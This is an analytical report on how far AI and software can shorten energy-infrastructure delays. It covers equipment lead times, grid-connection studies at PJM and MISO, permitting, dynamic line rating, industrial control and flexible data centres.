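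Manufacturers make a transformer's core from silicon steel, which Gallino says comes from a handful of specialised producers in South Korea and Germany. This steel and copper are also in demand elsewhere, according to Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*. Workers wind the coils, much of it by hand on the largest units, then dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at high voltage. A failed test can mean taking the transformer apart and rewinding a coil.

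Large transformers are often custom-built, so each order needs its own electrical and mechanical design. Software could shorten that step, but the order would still have to wait for steel and for a place in the winding shop. Standard designs that a factory could build repeatedly might save more time, if enough utilities agreed to buy them.

Manufacturers are investing in power equipment, but not all of the money adds capacity. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova paid $5.3 billion for full ownership of the transformer manufacturer Prolec GE and has agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, but these purchases change who controls the existing supply.

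### Transmission lines

A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. Developers spend years on permits before anyone erects a tower. They have to choose a route, study its effects on land and wildlife, apply to each authority along the route, and obtain rights of way (legal rights to cross other people's property). If one landowner refuses, the developer may have to change the route, and the new route may need new studies.

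Some of this is cognitive work that a model could speed up, such as comparing routes or drafting an environmental assessment. Much of the rest is waiting for people to agree. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects in the AI build-out that had been cancelled or significantly delayed since January 2026, and that local opposition was directly involved in 76 of them. A better application might answer some objections, but many opponents object to the project itself.

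Construction schedules also depend on the season. Crews may have to avoid soft ground or nesting seasons, and grid operators prefer to switch off neighbouring lines in months of low demand. A permit that misses the season by a few weeks can therefore delay construction by most of a year, and getting it those few weeks sooner can save as much time.

### Grid connections

Before a power plant or large electricity user can connect to the grid, the operator studies how the connection would change power flows and which upgrades it would require. The median wait for an American power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023 (Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Goldman Sachs now puts the median time from application to commercial operation at about five years, and Spencer and Singh find waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions.

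One cause of slow grid connections is the number of applications. Requests to the Texas grid operator from large electricity users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, so developers will never build many of these projects. Engineers still have to study them, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says the growing pipeline of projects is straining planning and regulatory systems. The other cause is hardware. If a study finds that a substation needs another transformer, the project has to wait for the transformer to be delivered.

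### How much of each delay is information work

The table is a rough judgement based on the causes above, because industry figures usually give the total wait without dividing it into design, manufacture and construction.

| Item and current wait | Information work | Manufacture | Construction | Waiting for a decision | Evidence for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine, 5 years or more | Small | Most of the wait, including the queue for a factory slot | Separate from the turbine order | Manufacturers' choices about capacity cause much of the queue | Fairly good |
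| Large transformer, 2–3 years, sometimes 5 or more | Design of bespoke units | Most of the wait | Small | As for turbines | Moderate |
| Transmission line, 4–8 years | Large: routes, studies, applications | Usually alongside permits | Large, with seasonal limits | Large: authorities, landowners, investors | Weak |
| Grid connection, about 5 years | Large: network studies | Equipment for upgrades | Upgrades and the plant itself | Developers' financing, operators' rules | Weak |

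The evidence is best for turbines because their lead times have grown so much while the machines have not changed much. S&P Global reports lead times of two years just after the pandemic and five or more today. This suggests that making a turbine takes roughly two years at most, and that about three of the five years are probably spent waiting in a queue. Many of these numbers come from manufacturers and consultants with a commercial interest, but the backlog calculation gives similar results.

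The five-year median for grid connections runs from application to commercial operation. It includes the study, the grid upgrades, construction of the plant and any time the developer spent looking for finance or waiting for a turbine. A gas project delayed only by its turbine could therefore be counted as a slow connection. Because paperwork takes up only part of the five years, faster studies could save far less than the full period. The median also excludes projects whose developers gave up.

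### Critical-path arithmetic

Suppose a project takes T years and w of those years are information work on its critical path. If that work goes k times faster, the new duration is

T′ = T − w·(1 − 1/k)

provided that no other chain of tasks then becomes the longest.

Suppose a transmission line needs six years of studies and permits followed by four years of construction. If the studies and permits went ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Even if they took no time at all, the line would still take four years to build.

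This result assumes that all six years can be sped up. If only two of them are analysis and drafting, and the other four are public hearings, negotiations with landowners and officials' deliberations, the line takes 10 − 2 × 0.9 = 8.2 years instead of 4.6. How much of the six years can be sped up matters far more than whether a model drafts ten or a hundred times faster than a person, so the most useful evidence would be project records that separate working time from waiting time.

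The illustrative gas plant from earlier would not be finished any sooner with the same speed-up, because its two years of paperwork run alongside a five-year wait for the turbine. The developer would still save money and could make some decisions later. Faster paperwork would shorten the project only if the turbine wait fell below two years, which is roughly what it was after the pandemic.

Planning can sometimes change a project's critical path. Power Magazine reports that manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without their rotors or blades so that builders could keep construction on schedule and install the missing parts on site later. An AI agent could look for more rearrangements like this. They don't make the rotor arrive sooner, but they let two tasks overlap, which may save several months on a large plant.

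### The view that the shortage is one of connections

Gillett argues that the main constraint in the United States is connecting new data centres and their power plants to the grid, and that the country has no energy shortage. On this view, much of the delay comes from rules. Grid operators take applications in order of arrival, so valuable projects wait behind less important ones. They also give little credit to applicants willing to cover their own power needs for short periods, although a data centre that did so in the few hours of highest demand might need fewer grid upgrades.

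The connection queue offers some support. About 2,600 GW of proposed generation and storage is waiting to connect, more than twice the installed capacity, although many of these projects may never be built. Conditions at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, look more like a real shortage. Gallino reports that PJM fell nearly 6,600 MW short of its reserve target for summer 2027, and that data centres in its region are set to add five to seven GW of demand each year while only two to three GW of new generation comes online. But slow connections also hold back new power plants, so PJM's figures are consistent with both views.

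Grid connections are a real bottleneck, but developers who avoid them by generating their own power soon run into the equipment shortage. A few data centres with their own gas plants have opened much sooner than they would have with a grid connection. Horton cites the Colossus data centre in Memphis, advertised as built in 122 days, which has used dozens of portable gas turbines. But such workarounds are taking longer as more developers adopt them. The IEA calculates that reliable onsite gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, and it finds no clear evidence that this route is faster at scale, given the turbine shortage. Horton adds that private networks for gigawatt-sized sites need the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid.

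If Gillett is right, software can help more than it could if the only problem were a shortage of power plants. Where existing lines have spare capacity, a faster connection study could let a project connect months or years earlier. Where a rule is the obstacle, a model could calculate how often a flexible data centre would have to reduce its demand, but regulators and grid operators would still have to change the rule. Where the connection requires a new high-voltage transformer, finishing the study in a day would only let the developer order the transformer sooner.

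## Grid-connection studies, permits and licences

Grid-connection studies, environmental permits and nuclear licences all take a lot of reading, drafting and calculation. If language models can shorten any part of an energy project, it is probably these steps. PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, is a good test case because it publishes its study times and has begun to use an AI tool on its connection applications.

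### How a generator gets connected

A developer submits an application with a site plan, proof that the developer controls the land, an electrical diagram and details of the equipment. PJM aims to point out gaps within 15 business days. The developer then has 10 business days to fill them, and PJM aims to accept or reject the revised application within another 15. PJM adds all the accepted projects to a computer model of the grid and studies them together, as one "cycle".

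The system impact study consists mostly of simulations. Load-flow analysis calculates how much power each line would carry, for example at the summer peak, and finds the lines that new plants would overload. Short-circuit analysis checks whether circuit breakers could handle a larger fault current, and stability analysis checks whether generators would stay synchronised after a disturbance. In the facilities study, engineers work out what equipment the connection needs and what it would cost. The planned times in the table come from PJM's *Interconnection Process Training* (2026).

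| Step | Planned time | What happens | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application review | 90 days | PJM checks applications and builds grid models | Documents and data |
| Phase 1 | 120 days | Load-flow analysis and rough costs | Simulation |
| Phase 2 | 180 days | Load flow again, short-circuit and stability analysis, facilities study of the connection | Simulation and engineering |
| Phase 3 | 180 days | Final simulations, facilities study of wider grid upgrades | Simulation and engineering |
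| Decision points after Phases 1 and 2 | 30 days each | Developers pay more, change their projects or withdraw | Decisions about money |
| Final agreement | 60 days | PJM divides the upgrade costs and the parties negotiate a contract | Negotiation and drafting |
| Construction | Outside the 690-day cycle | Utilities build upgrades and developers build plants | Physical work |

PJM requires a deposit before each phase. A developer pays $4,000 per MW to enter Phase 1, then raises the deposit to 10% of its share of the grid-upgrade costs and later to 20%. The developer of a 500 MW battery with a $50 million share would pay $2 million, then another $3 million, then another $5 million. Some developers withdraw when they see their share. Their withdrawal changes the power flows, so PJM has to rerun the simulations and divide the costs among those who remain.

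Withdrawals are common. In the first group of projects to go through PJM's reformed process, 306 entered Phase 1, 216 entered Phase 2, 130 entered Phase 3 and 83 reached the final agreement. Those that dropped out spent an average of 536 days in the cycle.

The studies ran roughly to plan. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three phases in that group. Projects waited much longer for the studies to start. Developers had applied to PJM between April 2018 and September 2020, but Phase 1 did not begin until January 2024, so every project waited more than three years and some waited nearly six.

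This history partly supports both sides. Cutting a 120-day study to one day would have saved four months from a five-year wait. But the wait grew because applications arrived faster than engineers could process them, so software that let the same staff handle several times as many might have prevented much of it. PJM reports that it has cleared the old backlog, so new applicants have less waiting time to save.

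### What HyperQ does at PJM

Developers filed 811 applications, totalling 220 GW of capacity, by the 27 April 2026 deadline for PJM's first regular cycle. According to PJM (2026), staff are reviewing them with HyperQ, a tool from Tapestry, Alphabet's electricity-grid project. HyperQ identifies sections of the application documents that need further review and helps staff assess them. PJM calls it "AI-enabled", which could mean a language model, a specialised model or both. Language models are good at finding the relevant passage in a long attachment.

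According to Power Magazine, the collaboration is also meant to automate the intake of applications, verify their data and combine PJM's separate grid databases on one platform. Planners lose time reconciling inconsistent databases, so a shared grid model could help every later phase.

The application stage has nevertheless taken longer than planned. On 3 August, 98 days after the deadline, PJM announced that it had accepted 715 projects. PJM (2026) reports that Phase 1 began on 28 September with 617 projects and about 169 GW left, 154 days after the deadline instead of the planned 90. These dates don't show HyperQ's effect, because this was PJM's first full cycle under the new rules and the review might have taken longer without the tool.

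PJM expects HyperQ to reduce study times, but its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says PJM will evaluate the tool's impact throughout the cycle, which should produce signed agreements in 2028. When the collaboration began in April 2025, a PJM executive told Kearney (2025) that it was too early to estimate the time saved. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy are "finding success" with AI in parts of the process. That may well be true of individual tasks, but even if application review took no time, PJM's planned cycle would fall only from 690 days to 600.

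### Automated grid studies

The three study phases take up about 70% of PJM's schedule, so automating them could save more time than speeding up document review. Most of the progress so far has come from conventional software that doesn't require a language model. For example, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses SUGAR, a power-flow solver from Pearl Street Technologies that calculates voltages and flows from the equations of the electrical network. SUGAR also builds the grid models, finds overloaded lines, selects upgrades according to MISO's written rules and estimates their cost.

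MISO tested SUGAR by repeating the first phase of its 2021 study, which had taken about 600 days from official start to final results. In ESIG's *Speeding up Interconnection Studies* (2025), a Q&A with MISO and Pearl Street, MISO reports that 99.2% of the results matched the originals. In *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, Westphal also credits SUGAR with saving substantial time in the 2022 cycle. Much of the 600 days probably went on assembling models and reconciling data sets, which MISO and Pearl Street acknowledge were sometimes inconsistent.

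MISO was using SUGAR only for Phase 1. Its engineers still did the stability studies with their usual tools, and utilities still reviewed the proposed upgrades. MISO hoped that a quick Phase 1 would leave more time for the later phases, and that the whole process would take one year by the 2028 cycle instead of three or four.

The whole process has been slower to improve. In 2024, pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* reported Pearl Street's promise of faster first-stage studies. In April 2026, RTO Insider's *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* reported further delays for projects that had entered in 2022, 2023 and 2025. A month later, MISO (2026) told the federal energy regulator, FERC, that new technology was producing study results in "record quick time". MISO was defending itself against a complaint, but both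 the reported delays and its claim could be accurate if only the first phase is now fast.

In the second phase of PJM's most recent completed studies, the system impact studies and the facilities studies each took 185 days on average. This suggests that instant simulations would not have shortened that phase much unless the engineers had also finished their equipment designs and cost estimates sooner.

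An AI agent might help with that kind of work, or prepare data and run a solver such as SUGAR. Agents' skill at coding makes this plausible. But EPRI (2026) lists "Agentic AI for Power System Study Automation" among its proposed research deliverables for the year, which suggests that such automation is still at an early stage. Vendors claim larger gains from other kinds of automation. An executive quoted in pv magazine's *Speeding interconnection through automation is a proven technology, says software executive* (2025) credits Nira's software with a tenfold increase in engineers' productivity. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't measure how long projects wait.

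### Rules that shorten the queue

Rule changes have had a clearer effect on queue size than software has. S&P Global (2026) finds the largest reductions where grid operators froze new studies or made developers prove their projects were ready. California's queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026. Nationwide, more than 750 GW of requests were withdrawn in 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by the American Public Power Association. Market conditions may also have contributed.

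A shorter queue leaves engineers with less work, but it does not necessarily mean that plants connect sooner. A progress report by the business group Advanced Energy United (June 2026) put the median time in a queue at 60 months in 2025. *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) notes that the group had not yet seen evidence of faster processing. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), however, reports faster timelines in the first half of 2026. PJM credits both automation and extra staff for its smaller backlog, so even where waits have fallen, it is hard to tell how much software contributed.

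In November 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a plan to halve its study time to one year. PJM would study generators and large electricity users together, remove duplicate steps and demand financial commitments earlier (PJM, 2026). The plan also relies on quick rounds of early analysis. Fast software would help with these, but PJM could not adopt the new process without FERC's approval. Some customers oppose the plan. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues that the combined queue would slow new generation and customer connections.

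### Signed projects that are not built

Many projects in PJM have finished their studies. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources* reports about 46 GW of signed agreements, yet PJM connected only about 2.1 GW of new capacity in 2025, nearly all of it solar. By the end of September 2026 the signed total was 49 GW, which would take about 23 years to connect at the 2025 pace. A single year of connections is a harsh measure because many developers had only just signed, but the gap is too large for recent signings to explain fully.

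St. John reports in *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* that these projects are held back because utilities first have to build the grid upgrades. A developer at EDP Renewables complains that utilities want several years for simple ones. The start-up Halcyon analysed PJM construction data and found that these upgrades were far more likely to run late than other grid projects. Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, blames the delays on utilities' incentives. Utilities earn a regulated profit on their own investments but not on upgrades that developers pay for, so they are likely to give scarce equipment to their own projects first.

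Developers also need state and local permits, finance and usually a buyer for the electricity. Thomas (2026), in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*, argues on behalf of PJM's power producers that developers lack transmission and contracts with data centres. Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*, reports that a developer which had already won a place in a faster review asked to change its project because of the turbine backlog. PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers.

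Many projects never overcome these problems. Of the American projects that signed connection agreements between 2000 and 2022, 41% later withdrew. A language model could help a developer prepare a loan application or compare equipment suppliers, but it could not give a utility a reason to prioritise the substation that the developer needs.

Slow studies do cause some of the later trouble. Many developers told Silverman that they had suspended permitting and equipment orders because they did not know when PJM would finish its studies. By the time it did, inflation had changed the economics of their projects. Suppose the study, permits and construction each take two years. A developer who completes them one after another needs six years. One who trusts the study date enough to seek permits during the study needs four. A reliable schedule could therefore save as much time as a faster study,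 and automation might help by making study times predictable.

PJM's new expedited track gives an idea of how long projects still take when the paperwork goes well. It accepts only large projects that have the backing of a siting authority and can start operating within three years. PJM accepted the first three in October 2026: two battery projects and a gas plant upgrade. They are due to come online in mid-2029 (PJM, 2026).

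### Environmental permits and nuclear licences

The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. The resulting statement for a large project can run to hundreds of pages. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI, a set of language-model tools that let agency staff search past reviews and sort public comments. A policy memo summarised in Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting* proposes extending such tools to states and local governments.

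Drafting seems to take only a modest part of the time spent on these reviews. In early 2026 OpenAI and the laboratory tested AI coding agents on sections of environmental reviews and estimated that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. If drafting took one year of a three-year review, a 15% cut would save less than two months. Newer agents may save more, but the review would still include field surveys, consultation between agencies and a public comment period.

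The same memo also recommends SolarAPP+, conventional software that checks designs for rooftop solar panels against building codes and issues a permit immediately if they pass. It can do this because local governments agreed beforehand to accept its results. Such an agreement is easier to reach for rooftop systems, which are small and similar to each other, than for a transmission line or a reactor.

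To build a reactor in the United States, a company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the design and site are safe, in an application that runs to thousands of pages. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that assembles the required engineering and safety reports from existing material for people to check and correct. The tool reduces the work of writing these reports, but engineers still have to do the safety analysis, using simulations.

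The NRC can also shorten its own reviews without new software. Its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, rather than the 27 originally scheduled. That saved more time than most drafting tools could, and TerraPower still has years of construction ahead.

Errors could offset some of the time that drafting tools save. Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions fabricated by ChatGPT. A fabricated reference in an environmental review would give opponents an easy argument in court, and one in a reactor application could lead the regulator to distrust the rest of the document. Newer models make this mistake less often. Ordinary software can check whether a cited report exists, but an expert, or a model that the expert has good reason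 to trust, has to check whether the report supports the sentence that cites it.

### Approval as a decision

An application only supports the decision to approve a project. Still, an uncontested project with incomplete paperwork would often get approval sooner if its application were flawless, because each round of questions and corrections takes weeks. In PJM's process, an AI assistant that found every gap before the developer applied could remove one such round.

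Better paperwork helps much less when people disagree about what they want. In 2025 PJM and its members spent three months discussing how to connect data centres without running short of power. The participants produced 12 proposals, but none won the required supermajority in an advisory vote. They disagreed over who should pay and who should go without power in an emergency, and more drafts would not have settled that.

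The need for local consent is a similar limit. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026, and they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes restrict electricity users rather than power plants, so they are only indirect evidence about energy supply. But St. John also describes rising rural opposition to solar and wind farms, and reports that Ohio is making it harder for clean energy projects to get permits. A model could help a developer find a less contentious site, but some residents would still refuse, as they are entitled to do.

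Opponents can sue over the quality of a project's environmental review, so courts can delay the project even after an agency has approved it. A more thorough review may be easier to defend in court, but the law matters at least as much. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what these reviews have to cover. This could let agencies write shorter reviews, which could save more time than drafting them faster.

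### Cheaper drafting and the number of applications

If language models make applications cheaper to write, developers may submit more of them, and the extra volume could use up the time that automation saves. This is a risk where applying costs little. The risk is smaller in PJM because the deposit, $2 million for a 500 MW project, is far more than the cost of drafting. Deposits have not kept the number of applications low, since PJM still received 811, but they give developers a reason to withdraw early. Nearly 100 accepted projects withdrew before Phase 1, while their developers could still get their money back.

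Objections are different, because writing one is often most of the work. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to write objections to planning applications for residents, for a small fee. Some of these objections will raise problems that the developer should have dealt with, and residents who could never afford a planning lawyer gain a better chance of being heard. Planning officers still have to consider every objection. Using models to group similar letters and summarise the arguments would keep the reading manageable, but a new and valid point about flood risk may still require another survey. A grid operator can discourage speculative applications by charging developers more, but a planning authority could hardly do the same to residents who object.

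## Savings from existing grids and plants, and AI's own energy demand

A utility that gets more power through an existing line avoids most of the studies, permits and hearings that a new line needs. Cement works, steel mills and data centres can also get more from their equipment if operators know its condition from minute to minute. Specialised models and conventional control software do most of this work, and LLMs have so far done only a small part of it.

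| Method | What operators measure | What software computes | What they must install | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line ratings that follow the weather | Wind, sun, air temperature, sometimes the line's sag | The current a line can safely carry | Sensors or weather feeds, a link to the control room | Physical formulas, with specialised models for forecasts |
| Rerouting of power | Flows, voltages, switch positions | Switch settings that avoid overloads | Remote-controlled switches, sometimes flow-control devices | Conventional solvers, with specialised models mostly in trials |
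| Failure prediction | Temperature, vibration, gases in transformer oil, photographs | The risk that a part will soon fail | Sensors, cameras, a maintenance database | Specialised models; LLMs can search repair records |
| Process control | Temperatures, pressures, composition of fuel and materials | Settings that meet the quality standard with less energy | Sensors, stored data, a link to the plant's controls | Specialised models |
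| Flexible data centres | Power draw and the progress of each computing job | Which jobs to slow, pause or move | Control software, a link to the grid operator | Specialised models |

### Line ratings that follow the weather

Current heats a power line, and the hot metal expands and sags towards the ground. The line's temperature is steady when the heat it gains equals the heat it loses:

I²R + q_sun = q_air + q_rad

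Here I is the current, R is the line's resistance per metre, q_sun is heat from sunlight, q_air is heat that the surrounding air carries away and q_rad is heat the line radiates. At the highest safe temperature, the current is

I_max = √((q_air + q_rad − q_sun)/R)

Grid operators traditionally limit the current in a power line to a fixed value that assumes hot, sunny weather with little wind. Dynamic line rating sets the limit according to the actual weather. Raising the current by 25% produces about 56% more heat in the metal, and a light breeze can often remove the extra heat. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their fixed limit for about 90% of the year. Occasionally the true limit is below the fixed one, so dynamic rating also shows operators when the fixed limit is unsafe.

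The savings can be large where a line is a bottleneck. The American utility PPL saved $65 million in a year on one line by avoiding congestion costs, which arise when a full line forces the operator to use more expensive power plants. Equipping a line typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the equipment probably paid for itself within about a week. Savings on most lines would be much smaller. The French grid operator RTE estimates that it needs the technology on only 20 lines to get the greatest benefit.

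The 175 GW of transmission capacity on the IEA's overview page is the top of the 115–175 GW range that *Energy and AI* gives for dynamic line rating. The IEA acknowledges that dynamic line rating does not necessarily rely on AI. The range equals a gain of 20–30% on about 580 GW of lines, which is probably how the IEA calculated it. AI itself can contribute a smaller amount by forecasting ratings and helping operators decide when to use the extra capacity.

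Extra transmission capacity also doesn't generate electricity, so a line can deliver more only if a power plant has more to send. This limits a comparison that IEA analysts make in RiEnergia, where they write that 175 GW of extra capacity is potentially more than the growth in data centres' power needs to 2030. Spencer and Singh project a smaller increase in installed data-centre capacity, of 112 GW. The extra transmission capacity tends to shrink on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners push up demand. It suits wind farms better than data centres that run day and night, because the wind that drives the turbines also cools the lines. Long lines often reach voltage or stability limits before they overheat, and a weather-based rating does not raise those limits.

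### Rerouting power and predicting failures

Electricity divides between parallel lines according to their impedance, their opposition to alternating current. Suppose two lines connect the same cities, each can carry 300 MW, and one has half the impedance of the other. That line carries twice as much power, so it reaches its limit when the other carries only 150 MW. A device that raised the first line's impedance to match the second's would let both carry 300 MW, increasing the total from 450 to 600 MW.

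Operators can also redirect power by opening and closing switches in substations, which costs very little if the switches already exist. Choosing the right combination is hard because fifty switches have about a million billion possible settings, and a setting that relieves one line may overload another. RTE has run competitions in which software agents operate a simulated grid, and China's State Grid uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to optimise how it runs its network. Operators can check a proposed change with a conventional power-flow calculation before making it, so a mistaken proposal need not cause a blackout.

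Grid operators are nevertheless cautious about using AI in the control room. In an IEA survey of operators in 13 countries, 23% used AI in real-time operation, 54% in planning grid development, and nearly 70% in maintenance and asset planning. Only 8% used generative AI to diagnose faults. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 13, in which 8% would be one operator, so they show a general preference for using AI in slower decisions but are not precise adoption rates.

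Failure prediction suits that preference because engineers have days or weeks to check a warning. Spencer and Singh report that AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers in the United States and have significantly reduced outages, though the evidence comes from the vendor, C3.ai. Even a modest success rate would be valuable, since a new large transformer takes two to three years to arrive. But a utility still needs spare parts and a repair crew to act on a warning, and each false alarm may take healthy equipment out of service.

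When a fault occurs on the grid, software can help crews find it. The IEA estimates that fault detection and location can shorten outages by 30–50%, but this does not increase how much power the grid can carry on a normal day.

### Process control in steel, cement and chemicals

Operators of kilns and furnaces usually leave a safety margin by running them hotter than necessary or adding extra amounts of an expensive ingredient, because they find out only later whether a batch met the standard. A model trained on the plant's records can predict quality earlier and recommend settings that leave a smaller margin. If a plant aims for two standard deviations above the minimum quality, reducing variation by 15% shrinks that margin by 15%. With software from Fero Labs, the Brazilian steelmaker Gerdau cut its quality variation by 15% and used its ferroalloys (the metals it adds to steel) more efficiently.

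The energy savings from AI in heavy industry are mostly a few per cent. The IEA reports a 3% saving at an ArcelorMittal steel plant in Luxembourg, which expects to recover its costs in less than two years. At a cement plant in Czechia, energy use fell by 2.2% and fuel costs by 4.1%. The IEA gives a range of 2–6% for energy-intensive industries, including chemicals. Newer AI may have less to improve in chemical plants, because many have long used predictive control, which calculates several steps ahead how a change in temperature or flow will affect a reactor.

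Some of this software also increases output. Cement is a mixture of clinker, the lumps that come out of the kiln, and other ground materials. The German start-up Alcemy sells software that has let plants reduce the share of clinker by about 3.5% on average, and more than a third of German cement plants use it. Where the kiln limits production, the same clinker could go into about 3.6% more cement without another kiln, if the plant has enough substitute material, such as slag or limestone. This is good evidence that software can relieve a physical bottleneck, although the gain is small and comes from a specialised model.

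### Data centres that cut their load at peak hours

Grid planners usually assume that a data centre will draw full power in the hour when the grid is most strained. If it could use less in that hour, it might connect before anyone builds a new line or power plant. Spencer and Singh calculate that flexibility in 0.1–1% of hours (about 9 to 88 hours a year) would make enough room in existing electricity systems for all the data centres they expect by 2035. Power plants would still have to generate more electricity in the other hours, and some substations could still be full.

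Emerald AI, an American start-up, makes Conductor, software that cuts data centres' power use at peak demand. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes its first field trial, on 256 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Two utilities wanted the cluster's power use to fall by 25% for three hours at peak demand, with gradual changes over 15 minutes and no surge afterwards. The team sorted jobs into four tiers, from those that had to keep full speed to those whose average output could fall by half. Conductor then limited the chips' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. It met the targets at both peaks and in all 33 experiments, without slowing any job more than its tier allowed.

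These results depend on the team's mix of jobs. In one mix, jobs that had to keep full speed occupied 14 of the 32 machines. If every machine drew the same power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by about 44% to lower the total by 25%. Another mix had no such jobs, although half of it was inference (running trained models). A data centre that spent 80% of its power on urgent live queries could not reach a 25% cut even if it stopped everything else.

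Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report a more demanding trial in London. For five days, 96 newer GPUs in a 130-kilowatt cluster ran training and batch jobs that Conductor had no advance schedule for. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds in one emergency test and by 40% within about a minute in others. It also sustained cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours, and met all 200-plus power targets.

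The London mix did not include live queries, which the team tested separately in the United States. During a winter peak, the team moved 10% of live traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois. This relieves the grid in Virginia by lowering demand there, but it adds demand in Illinois, where the company must have chips free to do the work.

Emerald AI's staff led both studies, so independent trials would be useful. However, utilities set the requirements in Phoenix, and the London study used meters on the racks as well as the chips' own readings. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results would hold at larger scale, since a large AI data centre can draw more than 100 MW, nearly 800 times as much as the London cluster. By contrast, Spencer and Singh describe a European platform that already controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings and can reduce demand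 by 2 GW.

Spencer and Singh also point to obstacles outside the software. A company that rents out data-centre space may not know which of its tenants' jobs can wait, and its contracts may penalise interruptions. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so owners want to keep them busy. AI data centres can cost $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000–10,000 a year when spread over five years. If output fell in proportion to power, a 25% cut for 200 hours would lose about 0.6% of a year's computing, worth roughly $50 per kilowatt. Opening a year earlier would be worth more than a hundred times as much. Owners should therefore accept occasional cuts in exchange for a faster connection, even if ordinary payments for flexibility do not interest them.

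Companies are beginning to organise around this bargain. Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026). The next month it founded the AI Energy Management Alliance with Google and Nvidia, and the group launched with 18 members, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026), written for Emerald AI. Nvidia's announcement, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), lists energy storage and onsite generation as well as shifting computing work. Batteries can supply power for live queries that software cannot delay, but someone has to build and install them.

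### How the IEA estimated the wider savings

The IEA bases its savings estimates on its Widespread Adoption Case. It takes the effects of AI applications already in use from published case studies and scales them up to whole sectors by 2035. The case assumes that companies overcome many of today's obstacles, but that some regions still lack digital infrastructure. It excludes applications that don't exist yet, and it ignores rebound effects, in which savings lead people to use more energy. The IEA calls the case ambitious and sees no momentum that would ensure it happens.

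The $110 billion a year comes from power plants, although the overview page mentions it alongside transmission capacity. About $40 billion would come from cheaper operation and maintenance, $40 billion from burning less fuel and up to $35 billion from running plants for four more years. The fuel estimate requires coal and gas plants to produce 6–8% more electricity from the same fuel. That gain looks optimistic for better operation alone, because a plant's design determines most of its efficiency.

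Longer plant lives matter most for equipment shortages. They would delay the retirement of 435 GW of capacity by 2035. That total includes 60 GW of gas plants, equal to about a year's output from the leading turbine manufacturers. It also includes 170 GW of coal plants, which governments may want to close whatever their condition.

The estimate of 13.5 EJ a year covers industry, transport and buildings. Industry provides about 8 EJ and transport more than 4.5 EJ, leaving roughly 1 EJ for buildings. Within industry, the larger share comes from light manufacturing, where companies have paid less attention to energy use. The IEA cites factories that reduced energy use per unit of output by 25–42%, but these factories also introduced robots and digital twins (computer models of the factory), so process control alone does not explain the reductions.

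The method probably overstates what a typical company would save, because companies and vendors are more likely to publish successes than failures, and the first factories to adopt AI tend to have the best data. Even so, savings of a few per cent in heavy industry are believable, because several plants have achieved them and recovered the cost quickly. The estimates for light industry are much less certain. Full digitalisation there would raise the potential savings from 5.2 EJ to about 7.5 EJ, so much of the result depends on how many factories have sensors.

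### Skills, data and sensors

Energy companies told the IEA that their greatest barrier to adopting AI was a lack of digital skills. From 2018 to 2024, AI professionals made up a 40% smaller share of the workforce in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in industries such as finance and education. Data is another problem because utilities keep records of demand, faults and equipment in separate systems that often do not work together, and security rules limit what they can share. Policies on open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption.

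LLMs could help substantially here, even though specialised models do the forecasting and control. A coding agent can write software to connect old databases, or help a plant engineer build and test a model without hiring a specialist. The survey dates from 2025, and agents have since become much better at programming, so the barrier companies ranked first may now be the easiest to lower. There is still little evidence on how many plants have adopted new controls because of such help.

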